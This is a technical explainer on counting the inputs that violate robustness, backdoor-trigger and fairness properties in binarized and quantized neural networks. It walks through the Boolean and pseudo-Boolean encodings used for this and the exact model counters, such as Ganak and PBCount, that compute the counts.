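# Counting the inputs on which a binarized or quantized neural network violates a property

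## Discrete networks, properties and the question of how many inputs fail

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. A classifier, the most common kind in this literature, takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a class, such as the digit it shows. Trained classifiers make mistakes, some of them on inputs that differ only trivially from ones they get right. An engineer who wants to use one in a car or a medical implant therefore needs firmer evidence than its score on a test set. Formal verification offers a proof about every input in some set.

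Most verification tools determine whether any input in a given set violates a property. Quantitative verification counts the inputs that do. This count exists only when the inputs are countable, so much of the work concerns networks whose values all come from a small finite set.

### Binarized networks

In a binarized neural network (BNN), each weight and each activation (the value that one neuron passes to the next layer) is either +1 or −1. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, describe the standard form as a chain of internal blocks followed by one output block. An internal block takes a list of ±1 values x₁, …, xₙ and computes each of its outputs in three steps. The first is linear:

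t = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here every weight w is +1 or −1, while the bias b may be any real number. Then comes batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the result:

u = α · (t − μ)/σ + γ

Training sets α, μ, σ and γ for each neuron, and they stay constant afterwards. In the final sign step, the neuron outputs +1 if u ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

The output block computes one linear score per class and returns the class with the highest score (argmax). If two classes tie, the network returns the one listed first. Counting requires a fixed rule for ties, because a different rule would assign some inputs to a different class.

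The running example in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) includes a neuron with three inputs, all weights equal to +1, b = −2, α = 0.8, μ = −0.37, σ = 1 and γ = 2. On the input (+1, +1, −1), the linear step gives −1, normalisation gives 0.8 · (−1 + 0.37) + 2 = 1.496, and the neuron outputs +1. On (+1, −1, −1), the linear step gives −3, normalisation gives −0.104, and the neuron outputs −1. The real-valued constants only determine where the output switches from −1 to +1, so a logical formula can represent a BNN exactly.

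Definitions of a binarized network vary a little. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, count a network as binarized if its weights, its activations or both are binary. In the counting literature, the weights, activations and inputs are all binary. Baluta and colleagues, for example, shrank the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard image collection, from 28×28 to 10×10 pixels and turned every pixel black or white, so that each image was 100 bits.

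### Networks with a few bits per number

A quantized network stores and computes its numbers with a small, fixed number of bits, and a BNN is the one-bit case. The usual format is fixed point, with q bits in all and d of them after the binary point. Downing, Eiers and colleagues, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, used eight bits with four after the point, which gives numbers from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. The hardware can treat each number as an integer. For example, 2.75 has the bit pattern 0010.1100, which without the point is the integer 44.

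Arithmetic in such a network differs from real arithmetic in two ways, rounding and saturation. A product of two numbers has twice as many fractional bits as the format allows, so the network must round it. Take a neuron with a single input of 2.75 and a weight of 0.4375, stored as the integers 44 and 7 in units of 1/16. Their product is 44 × 7 = 308, in units of 1/256. Dividing by 16 gives 19.25, which rounds to 19, so the neuron outputs 1.1875 where exact arithmetic would give 1.203125. If the weight is 3.5 instead, the exact product is 9.625, which exceeds the format's maximum, so the neuron saturates and outputs that maximum, 7.9375.

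Full-precision networks store their weights as 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers and need a huge number of multiplications to produce a single answer. People quantize networks to save memory, time and energy, and BNNs save the most because bit operations replace most of the multiplications. The verification paper *QEBVerif* (2022) gives the example of Tesla's self-driving chip, which it describes as storing all data and weights as 8-bit integers. Downing and colleagues have in mind implanted medical devices, where power and space are limited.

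Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) note in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that most verification methods analyse an idealised network over the real numbers and ignore rounding. A proof about that network may be false of the quantized network that the device runs, because robustness and vulnerability to attack do not always carry over between the two, as Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed in *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*. Rounding also causes problems for full-precision networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that floating-point error decides whether they count. For a BNN or a fixed-point network, a method that models the arithmetic exactly avoids this problem.

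### Regions and properties

An input region is the set of inputs over which one checks a property. One common kind is the Hamming ball of radius r around a given input u, which contains every bit string whose Hamming distance from u, the number of positions at which the two differ, is at most r. For a black-and-white image, the ball contains every image one can reach by flipping at most r pixels. Another common kind fixes the values at some positions and lets the rest take any value.

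A property is a condition on inputs and outputs that the network should meet everywhere in the region. Baluta and colleagues worked with three properties, which cover most of what later authors have counted. Here f(x) is the class that the network gives to input x.

Local robustness means that small changes to an input should not alter the network's answer. Given an input u of class c, the property is f(x) = c for every x in a Hamming ball around u. Any x in the ball with f(x) ≠ c violates the property and is called an adversarial input.

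The second property concerns a planted trigger. An attacker who controls training can train a network to return a chosen class whenever a pattern, such as a few pixels in a corner, appears in the image. The region is the set of inputs that contain this pattern, and the other pixels can take any value. The property is f(x) ≠ a, where a is the attacker's class, so a violation is an input in the region that the network assigns to class a.

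The third property is that a sensitive feature such as gender does not affect the output. Let z be all the other features of a person's record, and let s₁ and s₂ be two values of the sensitive feature. Formally, f(z, s₁) = f(z, s₂) for every z. Baluta and colleagues' formula counts the records whose output stays the same, so the violations are the remaining records in the region. The region must contain only valid records. Their census data has five categories for race, encoded in three bits, so they had to exclude the three of the eight bit patterns that match no category.

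Local robustness depends on which class is chosen as the reference. Zhang and colleagues use the true class of u, so if the network misclassifies u, u itself is a violation. This choice affects averages. The earlier paper *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested a 100-pixel network on ten images, and the network misclassified four of them before any pixel was changed. The average of 35.76% violating inputs at radius 2 includes the neighbourhoods of those four.

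### Counts, rates and the size of a region

The violation count is the number of inputs in the region that violate the property. The violation rate is that count divided by the total number of inputs in the region, which equals the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the region violates the property. Whether this probability is relevant to safety is a separate question.

The size of a Hamming ball on n bits is a sum of binomial coefficients, because there are "n choose i" ways to pick which i pixels to flip. With 100 pixels and radius 2, the ball contains 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 inputs. The size grows quickly with the radius, and faster still for the full 28×28 image of 784 pixels.

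| Radius r | 100 pixels, exactly r flips | 100 pixels, at most r flips | 784 pixels, at most r flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 5,051 | 307,721 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 166,751 | about 80.3 million |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 4,087,976 | about 15.7 billion |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 79,375,496 | about 2.45 trillion |

Regions defined by fixing some input positions can be far larger. In their trigger experiments, Baluta and colleagues left 96 pixels free, which gives 2⁹⁶ inputs, or roughly 8 × 10²⁸.

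The first two columns of sizes differ only slightly, but the difference matters when comparing papers. For three or more flips, Baluta and colleagues report the percentage of images at exactly that distance that violate the property. At three flips, they report an average of 26,631 violating inputs as 16.47% of the 161,700 images at that distance. Zhang and colleagues divide by the whole ball, which also includes images with fewer flips.

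The rate does not have to rise with the radius either. The count cannot fall as the ball grows, but the total number of inputs in the ball grows too. For the 100-pixel network above, the average count at radii 2, 3 and 4 was 1,806, 65,054 and 1,501,691, while the rate was 35.76%, 39.01% and 36.73%.

All these figures depend on the input space being finite. In a network over the real numbers, a region holds infinitely many points, and Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) explain in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* that the natural measure there is the volume of the solution set. Volume is less informative than a count, because a set with zero volume can still contain a violating input, whereas a count of zero means that none exists. A floating-point network also has finitely many inputs, but 100 pixels at 32 bits each allow 2³²⁰⁰ of them, and most tools treat the values as real numbers.

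### From "is there one?" to "how many?"

The established question is whether a network violates a property at all. Each instance in the 2026 contest consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the correct answer is either that the property holds or that it is violated. One valid counterexample is enough to prove a violation, so a network with one violating input gets the same verdict as a network with a million.

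Both the yes/no question and the counting question translate into logic. A literal is a true/false variable or its negation, a clause is an OR of literals, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses. A SAT solver takes a CNF formula and either finds an assignment of truth values that makes it true, called a model, or proves that there is none. A model counter returns the number of models. Zhang, Ge and Ma give the example (p OR NOT q) AND (q OR NOT p), which is true exactly when p and q agree, so the solver answers "yes" and the counter returns 2. If a formula states that an input lies in the region and breaks the property, the solver determines whether such an input exists and the counter determines how many there are. No known method is fast on all instances of even the yes/no question, since Goyal and Dutta prove that deciding whether a BNN ever gives a particular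 output is NP-complete.

Baluta and colleagues use a toy example to separate the question of whether a violation exists from the question of how many there are. A network with three input bits returns class 0 or class 1, and an attacker wants inputs whose third bit is 1 to be classified as 0. Four inputs have that bit set, and the original network already assigns one of them to class 0. The attacker's first attempt changes several weights but leaves the network's function the same, so the count stays at one. The second attempt raises it to two. A solver would report that such an input exists for all three networks. The counts show that only the second attempt had an effect, and that one of its two violations was there before the attack.

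Proponents of counting argue that training is a statistical process that leaves some error behind, so a violating input is to be expected, and finding one does little to distinguish a good network from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues write that for local robustness such an input "almost surely exists". Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, call purely yes/no queries potentially uninformative for the same reason.

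Downing and colleagues show what the count adds to a yes/no test, using two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. They let two of the measurements vary over their whole range, 33 values each, which gives 1,089 inputs. Both networks fail the yes/no test, but network A misclassifies 12 of the inputs (1.1%) and network B misclassifies 273 (25.1%). A count compares two networks on only one region, and the ranking can reverse on another. Over 11 such regions, A's average violation rate was 9.6% and B's was 4.6%. A's worst rate was 57.3%, and B's was 25.1%, the same as in the example.

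The premise that violations nearly always exist is only partly true. In a larger experiment, Downing and colleagues examined 160 regions around Parkinson's inputs. Their tool proved that 114 contained no violating input, found an exact count above zero for five, and did not finish on the other 41. In the BDD4BNN experiments, every image had a violating input within five flips for the 100-pixel network that misread four of its ten images. But for a 784-pixel network, eight of the ten images had none within six flips, though each of those regions contains more than 300 trillion images. When a region has no violating input, a yes-or-no answer gives as much information as a count.

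## Turning a binarized network into a formula with the same count

To count violating inputs with a model counter, one needs a Boolean formula whose models match those inputs one to one. The usual translation first turns each neuron into a cardinality constraint, which requires at least k of n given literals to be true. It then turns each constraint into clauses, because most solvers and counters accept only CNF. The first step is exact, but the second usually adds variables that the network does not have, and these can change the number of models without affecting whether one exists.

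Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues worked out both stages for yes/no verification with a SAT solver in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Baluta and colleagues reused the first stage for counting and proved which property a clause encoding must have to preserve the count.

### From a neuron to a cardinality constraint

Write S for the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. After the bias and batch normalisation, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

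α · (S + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0

The constant σ is positive. If α is positive as well, one can solve for S:

S ≥ μ − b − γσ/α

The right-hand side, T, is a real number computed once from the trained network. For the three-input neuron from the previous section, with b = −2, α = 0.8, μ = −0.37, σ = 1 and γ = 2, T is −0.37 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.87.

Next comes the move from ±1 to true and false. Each term wᵢxᵢ is either +1 or −1. Take the literal that is true when the term is +1: this is xᵢ if the weight is +1, and ¬xᵢ (not xᵢ) if the weight is −1. If L of the n literals are true, then S = L − (n − L) = 2L − n, and the condition on S becomes

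L ≥ (n + T)/2

In the example the bound is (3 − 0.87)/2 = 1.065. Since L is a whole number, it is at least 1.065 exactly when it is at least 2, so rounding up does not change the condition, although Baluta and colleagues call it a "sound approximation". The neuron outputs +1 when at least two of its three inputs are true, or x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. This agrees with the earlier calculations, where (+1, +1, −1) gave +1 and (+1, −1, −1) gave −1.

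Narodytska and colleagues work through an example with weights +1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. T is then about −1.27, and (2 − 1.27)/2 is about 0.37, which rounds up to 1. The constraint is therefore x₁ + ¬x₂ ≥ 1, which means "x₁ or not x₂".

Zhang and colleagues also give the formula for negative and zero α. Dividing by a negative α reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when S ≤ T, which means that at least (n − T)/2 of the literals, again rounded up, are false. If α is zero, the output is constant and depends only on whether γ is negative. Narodytska and colleagues change the rounding for negative α but do not write out the reversed inequality, so an implementer who copies their rule encodes the wrong neuron.

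### The output block

The output block compares scores, and each comparison of two classes is also a cardinality constraint. Where classes j and j′ have the same weight on a position, the two terms cancel. Suppose their weights differ on m positions, and L of those positions favour j. Then j scores at least as high as j′ exactly when

L ≥ m/2 + (b′ − b)/4

where b and b′ are the biases of j and j′. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, the two scores are x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and −x₁ + x₂ + 0.2. Both positions differ, so the bound is 1 + 0.7/4 = 1.175, which rounds up to 2. The first class wins only when x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1.

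If the network returns the first of several tied classes, class j wins only if it scores strictly higher than every class listed before it and at least as high as every class listed after it. Zhang and colleagues handle this by adding 1 to the bound when it is a whole number and j′ comes before j. Narodytska and colleagues assume that ties do not occur. In their formula, a tie for first place would require the output to be two classes at once, so no satisfying assignment would contain that input and any count would miss it. In the version that Baluta and colleagues print, both tied classes would count as the winner. A tie can happen only if the bound is a whole number, which is rare with trained real-valued biases but always true when the output block has no biases and m is even.

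A network with s classes has s − 1 constraints per class, or 90 in total for the ten digits. Most properties need fewer. Local robustness needs only the nine for the reference class c, because the network returns c exactly when all nine hold. A violation is an input for which at least one of them fails.

### The three-input network, input by input

The toy network of Baluta and colleagues has five hidden neurons and one output neuron. In the list below, each variable on the left is true exactly when the constraint on the right holds:

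- v₁: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2
- v₂: x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- v₃: ¬x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- v₄: x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1
- v₅: ¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- y: v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ ≥ 5

The paper prints the constraint for v₅ in two forms. The one listed here matches the paper's truth table. The other, ¬x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1, swaps the outputs for 101 and 110.

In the tampered network, the attacker has set the weight of x₂ in the first neuron to zero, and that neuron's constraint is now x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. The other constraints are unchanged.

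| x₁x₂x₃ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | Original output | v₁ after tampering | Tampered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
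| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the four inputs with x₃ = 1, the original network assigns one (001) to class 0, and the tampered network assigns two (001 and 011).

The count of 2 depends on a detail that the paper leaves out. In the bound (n + T)/2, n is the number of inputs with a non-zero weight. If the attacker changes only the one weight, the bound becomes (2 − 0.87)/2 = 0.565, which rounds up to 1. The first neuron then computes "x₁ or x₃", the network gives the same outputs as before, and the count stays at 1. If the attacker also lowers the bias from −2 to −3, T becomes 0.13 and the bound becomes 1.065, which gives the printed constraint.

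### Adding the region and the property

The region and the property become further constraints, joined to the network's with AND. For the trigger property above, these constraints are that x₃ is true and y is false. A Hamming ball of radius r around u adds one cardinality constraint, which requires at least n − r positions to agree with u. Zhang and colleagues show that for u = 11100 and r = 2, this constraint is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + ¬x₄ + ¬x₅ ≥ 3.

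Properties that compare two outputs need two copies of the network. For the property about a sensitive feature, the copies share every input bit except those that encode the feature. The same construction can be used to check whether two different networks agree. Narodytska and colleagues give both networks the same input and require different outputs, so the formula has no model exactly when the networks are equivalent. Counting the formula's models gives the number of inputs on which the networks disagree.

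When pixels have more than two levels, encoding them as bits can distort the count. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, represent a pixel that ranges over the whole numbers from a to c by c − a bits, and the pixel's value is a plus the number of true bits. A three-level pixel therefore has two bits, and its middle level can be written as either 01 or 10. Four bit patterns would then stand for three pixel values, and over 100 such pixels the total number of inputs would be about 3 × 10¹² times too large. Jia and Rinard add clauses that force the true bits to come first, which leaves one pattern per value. They did this to shrink the solver's search, but a counter would need those clauses to get the correct count.

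### How extra variables spoil a count

In principle, a cardinality constraint needs no auxiliary variables. At least k of n literals are true exactly when every group of n − k + 1 of them contains a true one, so one clause per group is enough. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, the clauses are x₁ OR x₂, x₁ OR x₃, and x₂ OR x₃. For 100 literals and k = 50, there are about 10²⁹ clauses. Practical encodings therefore introduce auxiliary variables for intermediate results, such as whether at least 7 of the first 20 literals are true, and combine them to express the full constraint.

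Many such encodings are only equisatisfiable, which means that the new formula has a model exactly when the old one does. This is enough for a SAT solver, but the number of models can change. *Model Counting in Product Configuration* (2010), which applies model counting to Mercedes-Benz product data, gives a small example. The formula a OR (b AND c) has five models. The encoding replaces b AND c with a new variable t, which gives a OR t, and adds clauses so that t implies b and t implies c. When a, b and c are all true, t can take either value, so the new formula has six models. Adding a clause so that b and c together imply t brings the count back to five.

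Baluta and colleagues give an example from the tampered neuron, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. They encode it with a 2-comparator, the smallest sorting circuit, which takes two bits and puts the larger in y₁ and the smaller in y₂. At least two inputs are true exactly when y₂ is. Clauses that run from outputs to inputs are enough to enforce this:

- y₂ implies x₁
- y₂ implies x₃
- y₁ implies x₁ OR x₃

If y₂ must be true, then x₁ and x₃ must both be true, but y₁ can be true or false because no clause forces it to be true. The neuron's constraint therefore has one solution, while the formula has two models. Projected counting counts only distinct assignments to x₁ and x₃, so it returns 1.

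Projection merges duplicate solutions but cannot remove wrong ones. Suppose an encoder wrote the comparator's clauses in the opposite direction, from inputs to outputs: x₁ implies y₁, x₃ implies y₁, and x₁ AND x₃ implies y₂. With y₁ and y₂ both true, those clauses hold for all four input pairs, so the projected count would be 4. Clauses in this direction suit the opposite kind of constraint, "fewer than k". *Encoding Cardinality Constraints using Generalized Selection Networks* (2017) uses them for this purpose. The encoder forces the k-th output to be false, so any k true inputs produce a contradiction.

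A neuron needs clauses in both directions because its output matters when it is 0 as well as when it is 1. If an encoder used only the output-to-input clauses and took y₂ as the neuron's output, the clauses would allow y₂ to be false on the input x₁ = x₃ = 1, although the real neuron outputs 1. Later layers could then produce the wrong class, and a correctly classified input could be counted as a violation. The encoder can prevent this by including the clauses for both directions, or by adding a second constraint that at least n − k + 1 of the literals are false when the output is 0.

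### Count-preserving encodings

Baluta and colleagues define the property that makes a projected count correct. They call it equi-witnessability, and Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), calls it equicardinality. Let φ be the original formula and ψ its encoding, which has all the variables of φ and possibly some auxiliary ones. The encoding preserves the count if two conditions hold:

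- (a) For every model of φ, some choice of values for the auxiliary variables gives a model of ψ.
- (b) Every model of ψ becomes a model of φ when one deletes the auxiliary variables.

The projected count of ψ then equals the number of models of φ. The projected count is the number of distinct assignments that remain after deleting the auxiliary variables from each model of ψ. By condition (b), each of these assignments is a model of φ, and by condition (a), every model of φ is among them.

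The comparator with output-to-input clauses meets both conditions. With the reversed clauses, (b) fails because x₁ = x₃ = 0 remains as a false solution. The conditions appeared before 2019 in *On Compiling DNNFs without Determinism* (2017), which states them for the Tseitin transformation, the standard way to turn any Boolean formula into CNF by giving each subformula its own variable.

An encoding needs no projection if the original variables determine every auxiliary variable. No two models of ψ then become identical when the auxiliary variables are deleted, so an ordinary model counter returns the right number. In a network, the input bits determine the first layer's outputs, which determine the second layer's, and so on up to the predicted class. Baluta uses this to prove that the input bits are an "independent support" of the network's constraints, meaning a set of variables that fixes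 all the others. Projection is necessary only when the clauses for a cardinality constraint leave some of their own variables free.

### Joining the pieces

An encoder translates each neuron separately and joins the results with AND. Joining two encodings this way preserves the count if the auxiliary variables of each do not occur in the other. Any model of the original formulas joined with AND then extends to both encodings at once, because the two sets of auxiliary values cannot conflict. Conversely, a model of the joined encodings gives a model of each original formula by condition (b).

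The lemma that Baluta and colleagues published in 2019 instead required the variables common to both encodings to be exactly the original variables of the two formulas taken together. Baluta's thesis corrects this and credits Jiong Yang with finding the mistake. The old condition excludes ordinary networks, because two neurons in the same layer share their inputs but not their outputs. It also allows cases where the count is wrong. Suppose one encoding uses z as an auxiliary copy of x, while z is an original variable of the other formula, and neither formula restricts x or z. Both encodings can contain x and z, so the old condition holds. The conjunction of the original formulas has four models, but the constraint that z equals x leaves only two. In practice, an encoder avoids this problem by giving each neuron's auxiliary variables fresh names.

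### How large the formula becomes

The choice of encoding decides the size of the formula. Narodytska and colleagues used a sequential counter, which keeps a running total in unary. Its variable r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, the last of these is r(3, 2), which is the neuron's output, and its definition is

r(3, 2) ⇔ (x₃ AND r(2, 1)) OR r(2, 2)

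In words, at least two of the first three literals are true if and only if the first two are both true, or the third is true and so is at least one of the first two. On the input 101, r(2, 2) is false, but r(2, 1) and the third literal are true, so r(3, 2) is true. Because every added variable has an if-and-only-if definition like this, the inputs determine all of them. The encoding adds roughly n · k variables, or 5,000 for one neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50.

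Other encodings use adder or sorting circuits, both described in *Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT* (2020). An adder circuit counts the true inputs in binary and compares the count with the threshold k. A sorting circuit moves the true inputs to the front, so the k-th output alone shows whether the threshold is met. Baluta and colleagues chose a cardinality network, which sorts only as far as the k-th output. *Compiling Finite Domain Constraints to SAT with BEE* (2013) explains that this reduces the size from order n log² n to order n log² k. It also describes totalizers, which merge unary totals in a tree and give better encodings when the constraints are not too large.

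The table gives orders of growth for one constraint with n literals and threshold k. O(·) hides constant factors.

| Encoding | Size | Auxiliary variables |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clauses | "n choose k − 1" clauses | None |
| Sequential counter | O(n · k) | Running totals in unary |
| Full sorting network | O(n log² n) | Sorted outputs and inner wires |
| Cardinality network | O(n log² k) | First k sorted outputs and inner wires |
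| Adder circuit | O(n) | Binary digits of the partial sums |
| Binary decision diagram, written as clauses | O(n²) | One per node of the diagram |
| Pseudo-Boolean form | Two inequalities | None |
| Native cardinality constraint | One line of input | None |

The smallest CNF encoding is not necessarily the best. *CNF Encodings of Cardinality Constraints Based on Comparator Networks* (2019) notes that sorting-based encodings are arc-consistent, meaning that once the solver has fixed enough inputs, simple clause-by-clause inference gives it every value that follows from the constraint. Adder circuits lack this property. Baluta and colleagues proved that cardinality networks preserve the count and strongly suspected that adders and decision diagrams do too. If an encoder defines each gate or node in both directions, count preservation already follows from the result for the Tseitin transformation.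 Baluta reports that these encodings perform about equally well with approximate counters.

Baluta and colleagues describe their formulas as linear in the size of the network. This treats log² k as a constant, but k can be as large as n, and log² n is about 58 for a neuron with 200 inputs. Their largest network had 100 input pixels, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, and ten classes, for a total of 51,410 parameters (51,000 weights and 410 biases). The thesis's figure is 53,010 because it includes the four normalisation constants of each of the 400 hidden neurons. The largest formulas had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, or nearly 70 variables per parameter. Building a formula took at most a minute, which left almost all of the 24-hour limit for counting.

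Yang and colleagues point to this growth, millions of variables for a few hundred neurons, as a serious difficulty for solvers and counters. One way around it is to leave the cardinality constraints as they are. Jia and Rinard write the neuron "v is true exactly when L ≥ k" as two pseudo-Boolean inequalities, which are inequalities over true/false variables with whole-number coefficients. For the three-input neuron they are:

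x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2·¬v ≥ 2

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2v + 1

If v = 1, the first inequality requires at least two true inputs and the second allows up to three. If v = 0, the first always holds and the second allows at most one. These inequalities have no auxiliary variables, so the count needs no projection. Yang and colleagues give the solver a single line per neuron that lists its literals, threshold and output, so the 400 hidden neurons above take 400 lines. The counter must then handle such constraints directly. Yang and Meel (2021), in *Engineering an Efficient PB-XOR Solver*, built one for pseudo-Boolean constraints that solved 912 of 1,076 benchmarks, against 802 for the same approximate counter working on clauses.

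## Exact counting by search, and why it is hard

Once the network, the region and the property form a single formula, an exact model counter can compute the violation count. Most exact counters grew out of SAT solvers. A SAT solver guesses a value for a variable, derives what follows from it, backtracks when it meets a contradiction, and stops at the first model. A counter must account for every model, but listing them one by one takes too long for most formulas. Counters therefore split a formula into independent parts and store the counts of parts they have already solved.

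### A small formula, step by step

Sharma, Roy and colleagues (2019) set out the recursive procedure in *GANAK*, which introduces the counter Ganak:

1. Pick a variable without a value and open two branches, one with the variable true and one with it false.
2. Propagate in each branch. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true.
3. If every literal of some clause is false, the branch has no models and contributes 0.
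4. Otherwise, sort the remaining clauses into components, which are groups that share no variables.
5. Look up each component in a cache. If it is not there, count it by the same procedure and store the result.
6. Multiply the component counts within each branch, and add the totals of the two branches.

Multiplying the components' counts gives the right total because any model of one component can be combined with any model of another. A variable that appears in no remaining clause can take either value, so it doubles the count.

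Take six variables and five clauses in a chain:

(a OR b) AND (b OR c) AND (c OR d) AND (d OR e) AND (e OR f)

Suppose the counter branches on c. If c is true, the second and third clauses hold, and the remaining clauses split into two components. The component a OR b has three models. In the other, (d OR e) AND (e OR f), the counter branches on d. If d is true, only e OR f remains, which has three models, and the counter stores that number. If d is false, e must be true and f is free, which gives two more models. This component has five models, so the branch has 3 × 5 = 15.

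If c is false, propagation makes b and d true. This leaves a free, and the only remaining clause is e OR f, whose count of 3 is already in the cache. This branch has 2 × 3 = 6 models, which brings the total to 21 out of 64 assignments. The choice of variable matters a good deal, because if the counter had started with a, at the end of the chain, neither branch would have split.

The cache can use a lot of memory. Ganak's predecessor, sharpSAT, identifies each component by a list of its variables and clauses. Ganak stores only a 64-bit hash of that list, so there is a tiny chance that two different components get the same hash and the final count is wrong. The user sets a limit δ on this chance. If Ganak stores too many components to stay within the limit, it doubles the hash length and starts again. Sharma and colleagues call this probabilistic exact counting. In their experiments, the result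 equalled the true count on every benchmark.

### Counting only the input bits

If a CNF encoding of a network contains auxiliary variables that the input bits do not determine, the counter must project onto the input bits. To do this, it branches on the input bits first. Once a component has no unassigned input bits, the counter only checks whether the component is satisfiable, and records 1 if it is and 0 if not. For the comparator in the previous section, this gives a count of 1 instead of 2.

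Ganak uses the same shortcut in ordinary counting when a subset of the variables determines all the others. A network's input pixels are such a subset if the encoding defines every auxiliary variable in both directions, so the counter needs to branch on at most 100 variables in a formula that may have millions. But the counter can then no longer branch early on a hidden neuron, even where that would split the formula.

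According to *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024), the exact counters Ganak and GPMC support projected counting, but SharpSAT-TD and ExactMC do not. These two therefore count a network's violating inputs correctly only if the inputs determine every auxiliary variable in the encoding.

### Counters that take cardinality constraints directly

Pseudo-Boolean counters avoid the auxiliary variables because they accept each neuron as a pair of inequalities. *Engineering an Exact Pseudo-Boolean Model Counter* (Suwei Yang and Meel, 2023) introduced the first exact one, PBCount. It counts without searching, by turning each constraint into an algebraic decision diagram, a graph that tests variables one after another and ends in a number, here 1 if the constraint holds and 0 if it fails. PBCount multiplies these diagrams together and removes each variable by adding the values for "true" and "false".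 When no variables remain, the diagram is a single number, the count.

The component (d OR e) AND (e OR f) shows why the order of these operations matters. Only the first clause contains d, so PBCount can remove d before it multiplies anything. This leaves a diagram in e alone, with value 1 if e is false and 2 if e is true. Removing f from the second clause gives the same diagram. Multiplying the two diagrams and summing over e gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as before, and no diagram had more than two variables.

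Suwei Yang, Lai and Meel (2025) returned to search in *On Top-Down Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting*. Their counter, PBMC, follows the procedure above but works on inequalities. Its cache describes a constraint by its "gap", which is how much the remaining variables must still contribute. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, setting either x₁ or x₂ to true and the other to false leaves a gap of 1 and the same subproblem, so PBMC solves it once. *Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (2024) added projection to PBCount, which then completed 1.40 times as many projected benchmarks as the best competitor.

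### Why fully connected layers resist these methods

Suppose the first layer is fully connected and has 100 neurons, each of which takes all 100 pixels as input and outputs 1 when at least 50 of its literals are true. A neuron's output is fixed only once 50 of its literals are true or 51 are false. After the counter has assigned 49 pixels, all 100 outputs are still undetermined, so propagation has fixed no values in the network. The formula has not split into independent parts either, because every neuron still depends on all 51 remaining pixels.

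The cache does not help much when there are 100 neurons. With one neuron, the 2⁴⁹ ways to assign 49 pixels lead to only 50 different gaps, so the search can reuse most of its results. With 100 neurons, two assignments lead to the same subproblem only if they agree on all 100 gaps. Each gap is a linear function of the 49 pixel values, and 100 such equations in 49 unknowns have at most one solution unless the weight patterns are unusually dependent on one another. Nearly every one of the 2⁴⁹ assignments (about 560 trillion) therefore produces a different subproblem.

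The same structure also makes counting hard for PBCount, which can remove a pixel only after multiplying together all the constraints that contain it. Here, those are all 200 inequalities of the first layer. The product of two diagrams can be as large as the product of their sizes. Yang, Lai and Meel similarly note that search-based counters' methods for choosing a good branching order may work less well when constraints are long or share many variables.

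In a Hamming ball of radius r, once r pixels differ from the original image, all the others must keep their original values. If the counter branches on pixels, it completes at most as many branches as there are images in the ball. The search is then little better than running the network on each image, and each branch requires propagation through the whole formula.

### Results on network formulas

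Yang and colleagues compared several counters on 960 robustness formulas from the experiments of Baluta and colleagues, allowing 5,000 seconds and 4 GB of memory for each formula. Ganak counted 424 of them and PBCount counted none. Ganak's reported average score, which treats each unsolved formula as taking 10,000 seconds, implies that Ganak averaged about 1,500 seconds on the formulas it solved. The approximate counters that the team also tested did much better.

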